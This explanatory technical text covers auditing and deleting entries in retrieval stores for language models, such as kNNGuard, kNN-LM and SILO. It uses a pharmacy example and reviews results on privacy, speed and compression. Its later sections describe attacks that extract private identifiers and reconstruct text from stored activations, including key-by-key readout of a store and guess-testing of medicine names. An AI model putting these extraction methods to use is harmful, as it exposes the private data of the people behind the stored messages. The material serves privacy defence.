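To repair a store, an operator must find the entries behind a bad reply, remove them and confirm that their influence is gone. The difficulty depends on how the system combines entries, what the model learned in training and how much the operator has compressed the store.

### What a log can show

For a simple vote, a log can account for the whole decision. At each of nine layers, kNNGuard takes a vote among the 13 nearest of its 100 stored prompts. From the formulas that Ronchetti sets out, entry $i$ has the following share in the score from activations:

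$$a_i = \sum_{\ell\,:\,i \in \mathcal{N}_\ell} \alpha_\ell \,\frac{w_i^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_\ell} w_j^{(\ell)}}.$$

Here $\mathcal{N}_\ell$ is the set of neighbours at layer $\ell$, $w$ is the inverse-distance weight and $\alpha_\ell$ is the layer's weight. The shares add up to 1, and the score is the total share of the entries labelled "rejected". An entry that appears at all nine layers with average weight has a share of 1/13, or 7.7%. The log must also record the vote based on sentence embeddings, which can override this score.

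Deleting an entry does not necessarily change the score by that entry's share, because the next nearest entry replaces it. Suppose 13 neighbours have equal weight and seven are medical, so the score is 0.54. If the operator deletes one of the seven, the 14th nearest entry joins the neighbours. The score stays at 0.54 if that entry is medical and falls to 0.46 if it is not.

The operator can measure an entry's effect on a decision by deleting it from a copy of the store and repeating the lookup, which takes a fraction of a second. The same test on a trained classifier requires retraining it without the example. This difference is probably the best argument that a store is easier to audit than a classifier. The test can miss the effect of near-duplicates, because deleting any one of them may change nothing even when deleting all of them would reverse the decision. The operator should also try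 deleting similar entries together.

Staff can't tell from a log why the model placed a message close to those entries. The cause might be the message's length, a medicine it mentions or something nobody has thought of. Staff can shorten the message or remove the medicine's name and run the lookup again, but they learn only about that message.

Logs are less informative for generated text. A kNN-LM that retrieves 1,024 neighbours per token produces 102,400 references for a 100-token reply. With steering vectors, the log can record each entry's share of the vector but not its share of the reply, because later layers transform the vector nonlinearly.

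*SILO Language Models* (Min, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023) presents attribution as one of the main reasons for using a store and illustrates it with eight examples. In one, the system had to predict the next word after a passage from the sixth Harry Potter book about a mass breakout. The correct word was "Azkaban", the name of the wizards' prison. The nearest entry in the store came from the fourth book, where a character describes being sent to Azkaban.

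A reader can easily see why that match helped, but Min and colleagues did not test whether people can use neighbour lists to predict or correct errors. The pharmacy chain could test this by showing staff the neighbours for some messages but not others. It could then compare how well staff predict the system's decisions with and without the neighbours, and how often their corrections work on new messages.

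### Deleting from three kinds of store

Deletion is simplest when every example has its own entry. After the operator deletes one, the store can behave exactly as if the example had never been there, provided the operator also recomputes everything that depended on it. In kNNGuard, this includes the average, the standard deviation and the layer weights. Removing one activation $h$ from a store of 100 changes the average $\mu$ to

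$$\mu' = \mu + \frac{\mu - h}{99}.$$

This small change affects every distance, so deleting a message about sunscreen could reverse a close vote on a refund question. Keeping the old average avoids this, but the deleted example still accounts for 1% of it. That hardly matters when an operator is correcting a label, but an operator who has promised a customer complete erasure should recompute the average.

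Some systems store only a centroid, the average of several activations. Removing one of $n$ examples from a centroid $c$ gives

$$c' = \frac{nc - h}{n-1}.$$

The operator can compute this only with $h$ or the text that produced it, and many operators use centroids to avoid keeping every example. If an algorithm formed the clusters, the deleted example may also have affected how the other examples were grouped, so exact deletion requires clustering again.

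Merging memories into one matrix makes deletion harder still. Jumle's basic rule writes a shift $\Delta$ under a key $k$ by adding $(\Delta - Mk)k^{\top}$ to the matrix $M$. Suppose a customer's dislike of jazz has shift $\Delta_1$ and key $k_1$, and a later memory has $\Delta_2$ and $k_2$. If the keys have length one and a cosine similarity of 0.7, the matrix after both writes is

$$M = \Delta_1 k_1^{\top} + (\Delta_2 - 0.7\,\Delta_1)\,k_2^{\top}.$$

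Looking up $k_2$ correctly returns $\Delta_2$. If the operator subtracts the first write, $\Delta_1 k_1^{\top}$, the same lookup returns $\Delta_2 - 0.7\,\Delta_1$. The deleted dislike is still there with its sign reversed, so it may push the model towards jazz. If the operator instead writes a shift of zero under $k_1$, the lookup returns $0.51\,\Delta_2 - 0.36\,\Delta_1$, which still contains the reversed dislike and also weakens the memory the customer wanted to keep.

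For memories that share a matrix, Jumle describes another version, which finds the best fit to all of them at once:

$$M = \Big(\sum_j \Delta_j k_j^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_j k_j k_j^{\top} + \lambda I\Big)^{-1}.$$

An operator who keeps both sums can remove a memory exactly by subtracting its terms from each sum and recomputing $M$. But the subtraction requires the memory's shift and key, so the operator has to keep a separate copy of both for every memory in the matrix.

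Some systems cannot delete individual memories. In *TASK Memory*, Zhao, Pu and colleagues list MemT-1.0 as one of these because it writes conversation history into a fixed-size trained state. TASK stores each memory's note and vectors separately from those of other memories, so an operator can delete both together.

Deletion also matters for updates. Zhao, Pu and colleagues tested a store of text notes that kept both the old and the new versions of revised facts. With Qwen3-8B, 53% of answers about these facts gave the old version. Automatically retiring the old note raised accuracy on these questions by 48.7 to 54.7 percentage points. A store of labels has a similar problem. If the pharmacy adds three entries that allow advice on sunscreen but leaves ten old ones labelled "medical", an unweighted vote among those 13 still blocks the question.

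### What the weights still know

Deleting an entry removes only what the store contributed. If the model also saw the text in training, it may still reproduce that text. SILO is designed to avoid this by training the model only on low-risk text, such as out-of-copyright books and permissively licensed code. Riskier text goes into a store, from which its owners can have it removed.

Looking up stored activations closed most of the gap between a model and one trained on much more varied text. Min and colleagues tested a model with 1.3 billion parameters on eight kinds of text, most of them unlike its training text. Average perplexity fell from 19.0 to 12.0 with kNN-LM lookup and to 16.9 with retrieved text in the prompt. Pythia, the model of similar size trained on more varied text, reached 11.3.

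The removal test measured perplexity on each of the seven Harry Potter books, with the other six either in the store or removed from it. Average perplexity was 12.9 with the other six in the store, 16.5 with them removed, and 17.4 for the model without a store. Removing them eliminated 80% of the store's benefit, and the remaining 20% came from books outside the series. The tested book was never in the store, so the experiment measures the effect of removing related text, not whether the model can still reproduce a deleted passage.

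A deletion can also be incomplete if related text remains in the store. For example, if a staff reply quotes a customer's message, deleting the entry for the message does not remove the quotation.

*Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) measured how much private text an attacker could extract from a kNN-LM. The experiments used GPT-2 and about 500,000 emails from the energy company Enron. The attacker could only request completions and the perplexity of chosen texts. The table shows how many phone numbers, email addresses and web addresses were extracted, and how many passages closely resembled a real email.

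| Model | Emails in the store? | Identifiers extracted | Passages reconstructed | Perplexity on new emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | no store | 0 | 0 | 30.28 |
| Original GPT-2 | yes | 35 | 591 | 18.41 |
| Fine-tuned on the emails | no store | 28 | 620 | 20.63 |
| Fine-tuned on the emails | yes | 54 | 656 | 16.12 |

Deleting the store stopped all leaks with the original model, but with the fine-tuned model it only reduced the number of reconstructed passages from 656 to 620. Replacing the private store with public Wikipedia text reduced that number to 561, because the public entries diluted the model's predictions.

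Huang and colleagues conclude that a private store leaks more than fine-tuning on the same text. Their results support this for identifiers (35 for the store, 28 for fine-tuning) but not for passages (591 for the store, 620 for fine-tuning). The results better support the conclusion that a store is no safer than fine-tuning.

When the researchers replaced the identifiers beforehand with random public ones in both the store and the training text, the attack extracted none, and perplexity rose only from 16.12 to 16.38. Cleaning only the store was not enough. The attack still extracted 16 to 23 identifiers if the model that answered queries had trained on the original emails, even though a model trained on clean text had computed the store's keys. Replacing sensitive details also requires software that can recognise them, which is harder for a customer's description of her illness than for a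 phone number, because phone numbers have a standard form.

### Recovering text from stored activations

An attacker who copies the store itself may learn much more than one who can only query the system. Recent results indicate that activations are not safe to keep after the text is deleted, even though a person can't directly read a list of 2,560 numbers.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different texts produce different sequences of activations in a transformer language model. They made billions of comparisons on six models and found no two texts with the same activations. They also introduced SIPIT, an algorithm that recovers the exact text from its activations.

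*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) describes a similar attack on GPT-2's last layer. The attack recovers the text from left to right, because each activation depends only on the current token and those before it. The attacker puts an arbitrary vector in place of the unknown token and adjusts it until the model's activation nearly matches the stolen one. The attacker then runs the tokens closest to that vector through the model, keeps the first one that reproduces the stolen activation, and moves to the next position.

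In its most accurate setting, the attack recovered 97.5% of 200 ten-token prompts exactly and took 27.5 seconds per token. In a comparison, SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts at 0.65 seconds per token. The attacker can tell whether the slower attack has worked, even without seeing the original prompt, because a wrong token leaves a large mismatch from that position onward.

Both attacks need the model's weights and an activation for every token. A kNN-LM store has an activation for almost every token and is even easier to read, because its values are the words themselves. An attacker who knows how a stored text begins can compute the key for that beginning, find the matching entry and read the next word. The attacker can then add that word to the text, compute the next key and repeat. This works even if the entries are in random order, as long as the keys are precise enough to identify the right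 entry.

A store like kNNGuard's is less exposed because it keeps only the last token's activations for each prompt. These results don't show that anyone can recover a whole message from those. An attacker can still test guesses by running them through the model and comparing their activations with the stored ones. If the attacker knows everything in a message except the name of a medicine, trying 1,000 names at 47 milliseconds each takes 47 seconds.

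A model's input is harder to recover from its outputs than from its activations. Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) say in *GPT, But Backwards* that no existing method can reliably recover the input from the output text or final word scores alone. Their own method used those scores to recover some natural texts of up to 17 tokens.

The pharmacy should therefore protect stored activations as carefully as the messages they came from. Signatures on entries prevent changes but not copying. For a store of only 100 examples, it may be safest to have staff invent the messages, though these may represent real ones less well.

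### How long an update takes

Abdelfattah and colleagues report that building kNNGuard's store takes under ten seconds, and they measured 7.95 seconds for 100 examples. They contrast this with 6.97 hours for LoRA fine-tuning, but the fine-tuning run used 13,854 prompts. Building a store from the same prompts took 6.89 minutes, about 61 times as fast as fine-tuning.

Changing one label requires no new activations, although kNNGuard has to recompute its layer weights. Adding an example takes one pass through the model. These times cover only computation. Staff also have to write and label examples, find the entries that caused an error, and check that the correction doesn't create new ones. For a small store, this work probably takes far longer than the computation.

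### Storage, speed and compression

Stores differ enormously in size. A kNN-LM store with 103 million keys, each made up of 1,024 two-byte numbers, takes up

$$103{,}000{,}000 \times 1{,}024 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 211 \text{ GB}.$$

A kNNGuard store with 100 examples, each with activations of 2,560 numbers at nine layers, takes up only

$$100 \times 9 \times 2{,}560 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 4.6 \text{ MB}.$$

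Searching the small store adds almost no computation to running the model. It takes about 2.3 million multiplications, while a model with 4 billion parameters needs billions for every token. Searching the large store adds more computation, because a kNN-LM searches it for every token it generates.

*Efficient Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (He, Neubig and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2021) measured this overhead on Wikipedia text and tested three ways to reduce it. A small network can predict when lookup is unlikely to help and skip the search. Neighbouring entries with the same next word can share one key and a count. Principal component analysis can shorten the keys.

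| System | Perplexity | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 18.66 | 3,847 |
| Full store | 16.65 | 277 |
| Half of the searches skipped | 16.67 | 530 |
| 40% of the entries merged into others | 16.86 | 446 |
| Keys shortened from 1,024 numbers to 512 | 16.40 | 991 |
| All three combined | 16.67 | 1,835 |

Together, the three changes made lookup 6.6 times as fast with almost no loss of accuracy, though the system was still only half as fast as the model alone. Shorter keys even improved predictions. When He and colleagues averaged more aggressively, replacing groups of keys with centroids and keeping only 20% of the entries, predictions became worse than with no store at all. Deleting entries at random worked better than this averaging, and better than deleting the entries that lookups rarely retrieved.

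The system can skip fewer searches when the model relies more on the store. In a test on legal text with a model trained on news, the store lowered perplexity from 106.56 to 12.64, and the system could skip only about 10% of searches before its predictions got worse. Fine-tuning the model on the same legal text lowered perplexity to 8.61 without slowing the model, which ran about 26 times as fast as the system with the full store. An operator who rarely needs to change or remove examples would therefore do better to fine-tune.

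*Neuro-Symbolic Language Modeling with Automaton-augmented Retrieval* (Alon, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduces RetoMaton, a system that skips even more searches. It adds to each entry a pointer to the next entry in the original text. If the model writes the word that an entry predicted, the entry after it is likely to be useful for the next word, so the system can follow the pointer instead of searching. Clusters of similar entries share their pointers, which lets the system move from one stored text to another. On Wikipedia text, RetoMaton avoided 81% of searches without making predictions worse.

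Min and colleagues compressed a store of 51 million entries to less than 2% of its original size, which raised perplexity from 16.4 to 16.8, compared with 19.7 without a store. At the same ratio, 211 GB would shrink to about 4 GB. They also found that, with a billion entries, searching one cluster instead of four raised perplexity from 14.2 to 14.6 and increased speed from 27 to 71 tokens per second. The model alone produced 1,829 tokens per second, though a slow disk exaggerated the difference.

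These savings can make auditing harder. After a merge, one entry may stand for examples from several customers, so the operator needs a record of who contributed to it before deleting anything. In RetoMaton, deleting an entry also means repairing the pointers that lead to it. With approximate search, the log lists the entries the system found but not closer ones it missed. A store of 100 examples avoids all these problems because it needs no compression.

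None of these measurements comes from a service with real customers. Abdelfattah and colleagues present kNNGuard as a tool for production systems, but they report only benchmark scores and timings. Google DeepMind's work on monitoring Gemini is closer to production, but it studies trained probes, not stored activations. To judge whether a store is less work to maintain than a classifier, the pharmacy would need to record how many staff hours each correction takes and how often the same kind of error returns.
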